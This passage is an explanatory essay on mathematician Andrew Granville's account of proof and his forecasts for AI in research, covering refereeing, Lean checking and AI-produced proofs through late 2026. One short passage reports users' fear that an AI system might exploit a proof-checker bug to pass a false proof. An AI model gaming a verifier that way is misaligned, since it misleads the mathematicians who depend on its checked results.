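# Andrew Granville's forecasts for how AI will change mathematicians' work

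## Who is Andrew Granville, and what does he think a proof is?

Andrew Granville (born 1962) is a British mathematician at the University of Montreal who works on number theory, the study of whole numbers, especially primes. Since 2023 he has written and lectured about how computers and artificial intelligence (AI) will change the way mathematicians prove theorems. He has forecast who will check new papers, which parts of research machines will take over, and how mathematicians will work together and train students. These forecasts all start from his view of what a proof is, which not everyone shares.

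Granville studied at Cambridge, took his doctorate at Queen's University in Canada in 1987 and taught at the University of Georgia before moving to Montreal in 2002. He had written more than 175 papers by August 2023, according to the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*. He and his sister Jennifer, a screenwriter, also wrote a graphic novel about prime numbers for general readers. He began to think about the nature of proof after a philosopher contacted him about some of his writing. That interest led him to assemble the articles on AI and mathematics in the April and July 2024 issues of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, with Maia Fraser, Michael Harris, Colin McLarty, Emily Riehl and Akshay Venkatesh. In *A Note from the Chief Editor*, Adem (2024) singled out Granville's leadership of the project.

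His main public statements on the subject run from February 2023 to February 2026:

- 17 February 2023: a remark in *Nature*, in the news article by Castelvecchi (2023), *How will AI change mathematics?*
- May 2023: the paper *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), which he wrote for the *Bulletin* project
- July 2023: a longer paper, *Accepted proofs* (2023), in the *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*
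- August 2023: the *Quanta* interview
- 30 April 2025: comments in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), where he admitted that the technology had outrun his expectations
- June 2025: a public lecture to the Canadian Mathematical Society, *Will AI really change how we teach and develop research-level mathematics?*
- 6 February 2026: a colloquium in Montreal, *Can AI develop true reasoning skills?*

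Only the abstracts of the two talks survive. In the first, Granville complains of hype but concedes that change is coming fast. In the second, he questions whether the AI companies' idea of mathematical research matches the real thing, but the abstract doesn't give his answer. Granville has made no known statement about the results of autumn 2026, which include OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates that solution to 8 September.

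### Proof as persuasion

Granville told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that the main point of a proof is to persuade the reader that an assertion is true. He said the best check mathematicians have is for many people to look at an argument from different perspectives and find that it fits with what they already know and believe. This gives mathematicians reason to hope that the result is correct, but doesn't make them certain.

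According to Granville, an expert who opens a new paper first looks for the overall strategy. If the work is very demanding, specialists in each technique then look at the parts that use it. Nobody checks every line. Readers skim steps that resemble arguments they have seen many times and concentrate on what is new. They also restate the argument in their own terms, because most of them want to use its ideas in their own research. In Granville's account, a proof is accepted when this process has made it part of how many people understand the subject. He likes to quote David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows with the approval of friends and then of the learned world.

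He calls the arrangement a social compact, and authors have duties under it too. His example of a breakdown is Shinichi Mochizuki, who in 2012 announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a central question about how addition and multiplication interact. The proof ran to about 500 pages in a language Mochizuki had invented, and he turned down requests to explain it in more familiar terms. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix translated enough of it to find a step they could not follow, and went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss it. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. Granville takes no position on the mathematics, but he criticizes Mochizuki for refusing to explain the proof in a way that others could understand.

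### Intuitive proofs, formal proofs and the programs that handle them

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. A mathematician might write: "Each number is twice something, so their sum is twice something." That is an intuitive proof, Granville's name for the ordinary written kind, which leaves routine steps to the reader. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, so that a program can check it. In plain English it would go roughly like this:

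1. Let a and b be even whole numbers.
2. By the definition of "even", there is a whole number k with a = 2k.
3. By the same definition, there is a whole number m with b = 2m.
4. So a + b = 2k + 2m.
5. By the distributive law, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
6. The sum of two whole numbers is a whole number, so k + m is one.
7. By the definition of "even", a + b is even.

A fully formal version would also derive the distributive law and the fact in step 6 from axioms, the statements that a theory assumes without proof. Granville says computer-made proofs are often more than a hundred times as detailed as human ones. He compares the formal method to a child who keeps asking "Why?" until the answers run out, and he doubts that the child still remembers the first question. A reader could agree with all seven lines above and still see the point of the proof, but this is much less likely with seven thousand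 lines.

Bertrand Russell and Alfred Whitehead tried to build mathematics this way on paper early in the twentieth century, and they needed a vast amount of space to reach facts like 2 + 2 = 4. Computers made the idea practical. A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs and helps users write them. The user enters a statement, and the program tries to justify it from what it has already stored. If it fails, the user breaks the step into smaller ones. Users often work through a theorem by proving lemmas, which are smaller statements that lead to the main one. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians discuss most, partly because its users have built a large shared library of checked definitions and theorems. Formalization, the work of turning an intuitive proof into a formal one, is laborious. When a team formalized an argument by Scholze and Dustin Clausen in Lean, the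 result was about twenty times as long as the original.

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a request, including proofs in ordinary language or Lean code. This process doesn't guarantee that a given step is valid, so it works well to have a language model propose a proof and a proof assistant check it.

### Robustness

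Granville thinks experts' verdicts hold up as well as they do, even though experts skip details, because a good intuitive proof is robust, meaning that its overall plan survives when a detail turns out to be wrong. He was in the audience in Cambridge in 1993 when Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any n above 2. One part of the argument then failed, but most experts still believed in the plan. Wiles, later joined by his former student Richard Taylor, found another argument for that part.

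Granville was directly involved in a second case. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced that, for any fixed fraction of the average gap between primes, however small, some neighbouring primes are closer together than that. They had only sketched the proofs of a few technical lemmas, but people believed the lemmas because they looked like known ones. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan built on the method and deduced that infinitely many gaps between primes are no larger than 16. This result seemed far too good to be true, so they retraced their steps and found a counterexample to one of the lemmas. Goldston and Yildirim later repaired the work with János Pintz, and their approach eventually led to the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Granville admits that the episode shows the risk of trusting a proof because it seems robust, but says he sees no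 obvious alternative.

Both of these plans survived, but experts judge robustness in advance and sometimes misjudge it. *Accepted proofs* also describes the case of Daniel Biss, who published in several leading journals in the early 2000s. The experts found his results feasible, but a mistake deep in one paper invalidated its main theorem.

Granville thinks formal proofs are fragile by comparison. If someone finds an error in one, much else comes into doubt, because nobody can read the details to see how much the error affects. This half of the contrast is less convincing than the other. Granville himself says that the formal proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) feels more robust than a one-off computation, because many of the programs behind it had already been used in other calculations. People who cannot read a formal proof can also run it through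 a second checker, which is close to what he later proposes for machine proofs.

### Where choice comes in

Granville also argues that mathematics involves more choice than its reputation suggests, including in its axioms. He follows David Hilbert, who held that any simple and consistent starting point is worth exploring and that none is uniquely right. Most mathematicians use the same ten axioms, a system called ZFC, which leaves some questions open. The best-known is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from ZFC, so they may add an axiom that settles it either way.

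Definitions are another. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to popularise Lean, gave Granville the example of two people formalizing Pythagoras's theorem. One places the triangle in a plane with coordinates and calculates a length. The other follows Euclid and defines only what it means for two shapes to have the same area, not area itself. The two proofs are different and, strictly speaking, prove different statements.

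Mathematicians also judge work by how interesting it is. The Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood used to ask whether a paper was new, correct and surprising, and only correctness has much to do with logic. Granville points to combinatorics, roughly the mathematics of counting, which influential people long dismissed as mere calculation. Endre Szemerédi proved a great theorem in the field in 1975 but, by Granville's account, did not gain general recognition until he won the Abel Prize in 2012.

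In his incompleteness theorems of 1931, Kurt Gödel showed, roughly, that no consistent system of axioms and rules that a program could list can prove every truth about the whole numbers, and that no such system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Granville concludes that computers cannot get around these limits, and notes that most working mathematicians ignore them.

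### Accepted and correct

The obvious objection is that a community can accept a proof that is wrong. Experts believed Goldston and Yildirim's lemma, for example, but it was false. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, describes what he calls the standard view, that a statement is a theorem if and only if it has a formal derivation. On this view, when a referee (an expert who checks a paper for a journal) approves a result, whether the referee is correct depends on whether such a derivation exists, whatever the referee had in mind. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli defines a proof as a correct deductive argument that people can share and verify. She agrees with Granville that standards of acceptability depend on the community and the time, but she keeps correctness as a separate condition.

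Granville raises several objections to Avigad's view. He jokes that it would mean Clausen and Scholze's result became a theorem only when it was verified in Lean. But Avigad requires that a derivation exist, and one can exist before anyone writes it down. Granville also says the view assumes that formal derivations are infallible. But a derivation is valid by definition, although people can be wrong in believing they have one. Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not support his case either, because they limit what a system can prove without changing the fact that a given proof can be checked mechanically.

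His better answer draws on Pythagoras. If two formalizations of a theorem differ in meaning, someone has to decide which one matches what mathematicians meant, and no proof assistant can make that decision.

Granville sometimes claims more than his argument seems to need. In discussing Mochizuki, he grants that the proofs are correct as long as someone can show that they follow from suitable axioms, which is most of what Avigad wants. His forecasts depend far more on his account of how mathematicians come to trust a result and learn from it than on any denial of objective truth.

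Even the narrower account has had a hard test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day all 175,187 files had passed Lean's own checks, and that a second, independently written checker had found no errors in anything the theorems depend on. He also explained why the theorems as written in Lean correctly express the hypothesis, which is the human job that Granville's Pythagoras example calls for. Rubinstein's readable guide had reached 265 pages but still did not prove the central inequality, only reducing it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

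The mathematician Kit Yates titled his first report "Huge news, if true". A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) no longer included that caveat, though he noted that a major proof usually takes months to win acceptance. He is only one reader, but he was persuaded before the experts had fitted the argument into what they knew. In Granville's account, being persuaded by a proof and fitting it into existing knowledge happen together.

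## Would machines replace referees?

In 2023 Granville thought that programs might one day replace referees in checking that proofs are correct, if the programs also checked one another. He left open whether they could do the rest of a referee's job.

### What referees do

An editor who receives a paper sends it to one or more anonymous experts. According to Granville, they usually first judge whether the result is true, new and interesting enough for the journal. Then they check the argument for errors, ask for clearer explanations and often suggest changes. Some help an inexperienced author rescue a faulty argument or prove a stronger theorem. Granville edits several journals, and he opposes hiding authors' names from referees because he thinks it makes them less generous. Referees tend to assume that an anonymous author should have known better, and they explain mistakes tersely.

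Few people outside a field could referee its papers in a reasonable time. Granville once refereed a 104-page paper that built on several hundred pages from the previous five years. It took him weeks, even though he knew the subject and trusted the authors' technique enough to skip some details. A newcomer would have had to learn the earlier work first. Experts also know where mistakes tend to occur. For example, an author may state an assumption once, early in a paper, and rely on it throughout. Someone who later quotes a theorem from that paper may overlook the assumption and apply the theorem where the assumption doesn't hold. An outsider would probably check only that the quotation was accurate, but an expert might sense that the theorem could not hold so widely.

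The experts in a small field often collaborate or compete with one another, so Granville sees little hope that they can be neutral. They may also undervalue unfashionable work. The London Mathematical Society rejected a paper in which Louis Mordell posed what became a famous conjecture in number theory, before the Cambridge Philosophical Society published it in 1922. But experts can also quickly recognise good work by an outsider, as they did in 2013 when Yitang Zhang, then 57 and unknown, announced a breakthrough on gaps between primes.

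### How errors come to light

Granville says that researchers usually discover a major published result is wrong when they apply it and deduce something false or suspicious, and less often by checking its details more closely. Even after someone finds an error, other mathematicians can be slow to hear about it. A faulty theorem by Daniel Biss passed the referees of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. Nikolai Mnev, a mathematician in St Petersburg, found the mistake, told Biss and other experts privately, and waited for a correction. After four years he made the problem public because he feared that others would build on the theorem. In 2017 another journal retracted a different Biss paper, from 2002, saying that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results false.

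The four colour theorem had a better outcome. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken argued that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of 1,478 arrangements of regions. They used a computer to rule out each arrangement, but their procedure had 487 steps and they documented it poorly. Granville has heard that readers found quite a few mistakes. Each was fairly easy to fix, but there were so many that few specialists trusted the details. In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas followed the same plan with 633 arrangements and 32 steps, which a strong mathematician could check in a day or two. Georges Gonthier later verified this version with the proof assistant Coq.

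### The Kepler conjecture and Scholze's theorem

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales proved this using enormous computer calculations. The *Annals* gave the paper to a dozen referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct. Jeffrey Lagarias, whose account Granville quotes, wrote that every assertion they checked in detail was essentially correct, but that people could not reliably check every step. Granville calls the referees' verdict "conditional but appropriate". The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales and 21 colleagues then wrote a formal proof using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and published it in 2017. Granville credits the formal version with describing the purpose of each step, but says that readers must still take a lot on trust.

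The referees of Hales's paper did all that anyone could ask and still could not finish, which is a strong argument for machine checking. Scholze's case is closer to ordinary research. He was unsure of one very technical theorem in his notes with Clausen and asked Lean users to verify it. They worked through the manuscript line by line. Lean displayed what remained to be proved at each point, and the team looked for the next steps in the manuscript or asked Scholze. By June 2021, after about six months, they had verified the part he was worried about.

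They found that the original argument assumed a certain quantity reached its smallest possible value, when it might only come arbitrarily close, so the proof needed some changes. Scholze said this was exactly the kind of oversight he had feared. He also realised during the project that a weaker theorem was enough, which let him remove a whole advanced theory from the argument.

Granville thinks the process closely resembled mathematicians checking each other's work. Scholze told him that a bare statement that everything was correct would have made him "extremely suspicious", because he was sure he had made some slips. He was convinced when he saw the team run into the difficulties he expected, and some he had not. He said it made no difference to him that a computer was involved. Scholze's account supports Granville's view, but his confidence depended on a team of people doing the translation.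 An author who gives that job to an AI system may receive little more than a statement that everything is correct.

### Why he doubts a machine's verdict

Granville compares a program that only reports "correct" to a parent who tells a child "Because I told you so". He also worries about translation. In 2023 people had to put mathematics into a form that Lean could handle, and he reports that different users had entered inconsistent definitions, though they corrected the ones they knew about. Sometimes the ambiguity is already in the literature. Buzzard pointed out to him that geometers and logicians use the word "topos" for different things, and that the difference can be quite subtle.

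He also worries about software bugs. Fixing one often creates another. Hales estimated that commercial programs contain about one bug per hundred lines, and that extremely careful programmers might get this down to one per 10,000.

Hardware can fail too. In June 1994 Thomas Nicely was calculating a constant from number theory to high precision when he discovered that Intel's Pentium chip made errors in division. By Granville's account, the company already knew about the fault and had decided to fix it quietly in later versions. Intel recalled the chip only after IBM refused to ship it, and put the cost at $475 million. Granville suspects that today's chips may contain more obscure faults, and notes that manufacturers have little reason to publicise them.

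Hardware faults like the Pentium's are the least serious of these problems. Granville proposes repeating a calculation on different computers, with different chips and software. If the results agree, he says, an error is so unlikely that mathematicians can safely ignore the possibility, although they still have no guarantee.

He wants proof-checking programs to form a community and referee one another. They would need a common language. The main programs of 2006 didn't have one, so they could not check each other's proofs. He also wants programs to produce short arguments that people can read, built from results already in a library, and to explain why a theorem is true. He says that, for people and machines alike, a proof is more susceptible to error the less anyone questions it.

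### An illustration with two checkers

Suppose, using invented numbers, two programs each accept a false proof once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false proof once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 times. But suppose a tenth of each program's errors come from a fault they share, perhaps in the compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the chip. Then both accept a false proof about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

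Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The user defines a prime as a positive whole number that is divisible by 1 and itself, forgetting the word "only" and the exclusion of 1. Every positive whole number meets this definition, so 100 = 1 + 99 counts as a sum of two primes, and the formalized statement has a one-line proof. Both programs correctly accept the proof, because it is valid for the statement they received. If one formalization in a hundred contains a slip like this, about one in a hundred verified theorems will mean something other than what its author intended, however many programs check the proofs.

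### What Lean's developers have done

Lean's developers have worked hard to make the checkers independent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small component, the kernel, which has to check every proof. So a bug elsewhere in the program should not let a false proof through. The developers also recommend running proofs through several outside checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others.

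For years people found very few bugs that could have let a false proof through. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, the outside checkers and other proof assistants. So Granville was right not to assume that reliable software is free from error. Some users also feared that an AI system might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner had not seen one do this unless explicitly asked.

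Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced a response in October. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent. Roughly, this means that con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless the set theory behind the argument is contradictory. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but a fault in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault.

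This is close to what Granville asked for, with different compilers in place of different chips. It also bears on his question of whether proof assistants can correct themselves if only their own logic checks them. The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which is somewhat circular, but checkers that other people wrote separately give some protection against a mistake there. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Breitner reports, the people who rushed to check it turned to con-leche.

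If the checkers are sound, someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof and read just the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. This is a good answer to Granville's complaint that nobody can read the details. It works best for a famous conjecture about familiar objects. A paper like Biss's, which depends on new definitions, leaves much more for people to judge. Granville suggested that formalization might be especially useful for such papers. It would force an author to remove ambiguities, but it could not show that the resulting definitions were the ones the author needed.

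### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints (papers that no journal had yet refereed) written by an unreleased model. They reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

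None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, although about 45% of the full collection did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Buzzard's project to bring mathematicians to Lean. These figures are weaker evidence for machine checking than they look, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the faulty one was more likely than not to be among them by chance. The error itself is better evidence, because it was a wrong sign in a calculation, and a proof assistant would have rejected that step for not following from the line before it.

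OpenAI had drawn the same distinction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The papers with code also needed scrutiny. Xena says that AI-written Lean code can be important evidence about whether a theorem is correct, but only after some tests. It adds that nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release by 12 November.

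### The pressure on journals

Refereeing this collection in the traditional way would take one expert nearly fourteen years, even at one week per manuscript, which is much less time than Granville spent on his 104 pages. In the rest of the literature, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The true share is probably much higher. Johannes Schmitt, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, says that some people publish long, technical manuscripts outside their main expertise without mentioning AI, although their writing shows that they used it.

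Preprint servers, which host papers before journals referee them, have started to respond. In October, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included news of a preprint cap at arXiv, the server most mathematicians use. Quanta Magazine reports that a new server, Hexagon, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand.

Hexagon's rule fits Granville's view that a paper's author is always responsible for its correctness, however carefully referees have read it. OpenAI signs its papers as a company. After experts accused it of research misconduct over earlier results, it told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). But referees also need someone to answer their questions. David Holmes, another co-author of the Leiden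 Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authors have traditionally been the people who could do this and would be embarrassed by a mistake. He doesn't think a language model can fill all of an author's roles.

No journal is known to have published figures on how AI has changed its workload or whether it referees formalized papers faster. Formalization should save referees time on checking proofs. It helps them much less in deciding whether a theorem is new or interesting, and it may not help at all if the author cannot explain the proof.

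Authors may now do more of the checking themselves before a referee sees the paper. In 2023 Granville thought formalizing a paper would take far too much of an author's time. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Buzzard, who introduces the post, suspects he would not have believed this in 2024. He and other leading Lean users still advise against rushing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

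The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reversed the usual order of refereeing, in which experts start with the strategy. Specialists could make no sense of the strategy as Alpöge outlined it, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". But machine checking alone is not enough to win the Clay Foundation's million-dollar prize for the problem. As Granville describes the rules, they require publication in a refereed journal, then a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, Alpöge could not collect the money before November 2028.

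## Which parts of research did he expect machines to take over?

In 2023 Granville expected computers to keep doing long calculations, to start proving small lemmas, and eventually to search the literature for useful results and methods. He doubted that they would become better than people at finding proofs. By April 2025 he was much less doubtful, and the results of 2026 went well beyond the limits he had described.

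### The tasks he named

Computers were already good at the least ambitious task, checking more cases than people can. The proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture both needed this. Granville also cites Rubik's cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In 2010 Morley Davidson and three colleagues showed that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position. They used algebra to reduce the problem to about 56 million cases, and Google donated 35 years of processor time, or roughly 20 seconds per case. Finding the 20 moves is the hard part, but once a program has written them down, anyone can check them by following along.

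Computers can also build a tool that a proof needs. Granville's example is James Maynard's work on small gaps between primes, which uses a sieve, a method of filtering whole numbers to find primes among them. Maynard reduced the problem to finding a polynomial in many variables for which a certain quantity is greater than 4. Given such a polynomial, a fixed pattern of numbers, shifted along the number line, must contain at least two primes infinitely often. Maynard used a computer to find one. Granville calls this a "400-dimensional sieve" in his shorter paper, but writes in the longer one that the polynomial has 105 variables. Granville was sceptical when Maynard told him the result. He repeated the calculation, got the same answer, and then tried variations in case Maynard's persuasive writing had hidden a mistake.

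Next, Granville expected machines to confirm lemmas, either by recognising a proof already in their library or by making a simple change to one. He thought programs would need less help with this over time, but wrote that "we have no idea when (and whether)" they would produce proofs of their own.

Granville gave a date for only one task, recalling a known result. He told Quanta Magazine in August 2023 that "maybe in five years' time", which would be 2028, he would describe to ChatGPT something he was fairly sure he had seen before, and it would find a similar statement that was correct. In March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a conversation hosted by OpenAI that AI literature search had already surpassed traditional searches. So the tool arrived in about half the time Granville predicted. But Granville specified a correct statement,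 and Tao didn't say how often AI search gets a theorem slightly wrong.

His most ambitious suggestion was that a mathematician who was stuck might ask an AI system whether anybody had done something similar, and the system could bring in methods from elsewhere that the mathematician would not have thought of. He did not say when this might happen.

### Why he thought machines would fall short

Granville did not see how language models could outstrip people at producing proofs, mainly because, he said, they are "not thinking". He said they use word associations based on many examples, so they seemed unlikely to go beyond their training data.

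He had some evidence for this in 2023. The AI company DeepMind had built a system, AlphaTensor, to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. It improved the known methods in about 20 cases, but never by more than 5%, and it didn't seem to have found any new general theorem. Granville concluded that such systems could beat people at spotting things by calculation where there was little theory, but had not shown that they could create deep theorems.

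But the premise has two weaknesses. First, a system can learn from sources other than human examples. Granville himself describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing only against itself. It could do this because the rules of a game determine who has won. A proof assistant can give a program similar feedback by accepting or rejecting each attempted proof.

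Second, a new proof may use only familiar ideas. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine in April 2025 that working with AI had changed his view of his own work. He had realized that much of what he found difficult depended on knowledge and working memory, and he now thought he mostly combined known facts in standard ways, with an occasional creative step. If he is right, a machine that only recombines what it has read could still do a lot of research.

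Granville's second reason concerned search. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. There are then 10²⁰ routes to try. Someone who can reject eight of the ten choices every time has only 2²⁰, or about a million, left. Granville lists ways in which people do this:

- They recognise which assumption is likely to matter most.
- They set an intermediate goal.
- They adapt a technique that worked elsewhere.
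- They try a few examples and guess the pattern.

Granville thought all of these were hard to program. Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers, who designed a theorem prover to work more like a person, pointed out that a new technique usually makes people more efficient but gives a computer even more options to try. They asked thousands of readers to distinguish their program's proofs from human ones. Granville found the results encouraging, but noted that the two men had chosen the problems themselves.

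AlphaZero is also a difficulty for this argument. By Granville's figures, it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for some rival programs, and compensated by choosing more promising positions. So by 2023 a machine had already learned to ignore most possible moves without being given rules for which ones to ignore. Mathematics has far more possible moves than chess, so the same approach might not work there.

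The third reason was that people understand little about creativity and intuition, so simulating them seemed "very far away". This is the weakest of the three, because engineers can build something that works without being able to explain it. Nobody programmed AlphaZero's style of play, for example, which grandmasters called alien. Granville also accepted Alan Turing's argument that computers can in principle imitate anything people can compute. He proposed a contest in which judges would try to tell a machine's proof from one by a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and wrote that machines would "inevitably" succeed. His doubts were therefore about timing, but he gave no estimate with any of his three reasons.

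### A limit that applies to everyone

Granville also argued that most provable statements are out of reach for people and machines alike. Mathematical problems often come in families, with one problem for each size. He counts a family as manageable if the length of the proofs is at most some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call the class of such families NP. A short proof may still be hard to find. For example, the factors of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 are hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Families whose answers can also be found quickly belong to a class called P. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

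According to Granville, a simple counting argument shows that the manageable families are a tiny share of all families of provable statements. He doesn't give the details, but an invented example shows how such an argument could work. Suppose nine out of ten provable statements of each size have a short proof, and someone picks one statement of each size from 1 to 100 at random to form a family. The chance that all 100 have short proofs is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. As the family gets longer, the chance approaches zero.

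Granville concludes that neither people nor machines can hope to prove more than a tiny fraction of what is provable. The counting doesn't support so strong a claim, because in the example nearly every family is unmanageable but 90% of the individual statements have short proofs. He is right that some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. This limit applies equally to people and computers because it depends only on the length of the proof.

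In practice, people run into this problem sooner. Someone reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish and would probably not understand much.

### His change of mind

Until early 2025 Granville doubted that AI would soon have a real effect on theorem proving. In April he told Quanta Magazine that the new systems "absolutely blow apart where I thought the limitations were" and that most mathematicians had "their heads buried firmly in the sand".

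He didn't say which result had changed his mind. The article quotes him right after reporting that a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024, and that ChatGPT had become much better at reproducing proofs and solving hard problems. He commented on the pace of improvement and did not predict that machines would prove famous conjectures.

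Granville changed his mind before many of his colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) identifies July 2025 as the turning point, when several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable then began to try them.

The April article also includes guesses about which fields AI would transform first, but these are not Granville's. The article suggests optimization (the search for the best solution to a problem) and other concrete fields where the same techniques recur. Some mathematicians named combinatorics, and others thought algebra would be easiest to automate because it relies so much on symbols. The first fairly famous problem solved by a language model, in May 2026, was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one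 unit apart, so it belongs to the combinatorial side of geometry. This supports the guess about combinatorics, but within six months AI had also solved leading problems in fluid flow and number theory.

In the abstract of his February 2026 colloquium in Montreal, Granville attributed to the AI world the argument that if a system can truly reason about mathematics, it probably needs only modification to reason about anything else. Companies therefore concentrate on mathematical problem-solving, including Olympiad questions. Granville wrote that this should provoke "questions, disagreements, perhaps even contempt".

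Olympiad problems have known answers and are meant to take hours, so it was reasonable to doubt that solving them showed much about the ability to do research. The following autumn's results removed most of that doubt about proving theorems, but they gave much less reason to think that success in mathematics would carry over to everything else. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers it possible that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

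### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Foundation's prize problems, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that the flow always stays smooth, either throughout space or in a repeating pattern. The other two are that it can break down, and these allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Williams reports that OpenAI solved the prize problem in September 2026 but does not specify which statement it proved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

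OpenAI's paper was 166 pages long, and the company took 17 hours to verify it in Lean. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalize as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison is also between hours of human work and elapsed time, during which OpenAI may have run many computers at once. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that machines had moved far beyond the lemma-checking Granville described.

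The machine's contribution to the Navier–Stokes solution is harder to determine. Alpöge and Buckmaster were already working on a rival proof, building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted about their progress. They had released three results checked in Lean but held back a fourth, on breakdown in a version of the equations with weaker friction, because the checking wasn't finished. A heated dispute followed over how to divide the credit between people and AI.

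OpenAI's October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Most of those results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's reporting as described by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a joint effort by Levent Alpöge and Claude, who had worked together for months. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline for the proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result he built on, to 16 November.

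One step shows what Claude contributed. Mathematicians long ago proved an easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated several times. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution accounts for three of them, there are at most four solutions.

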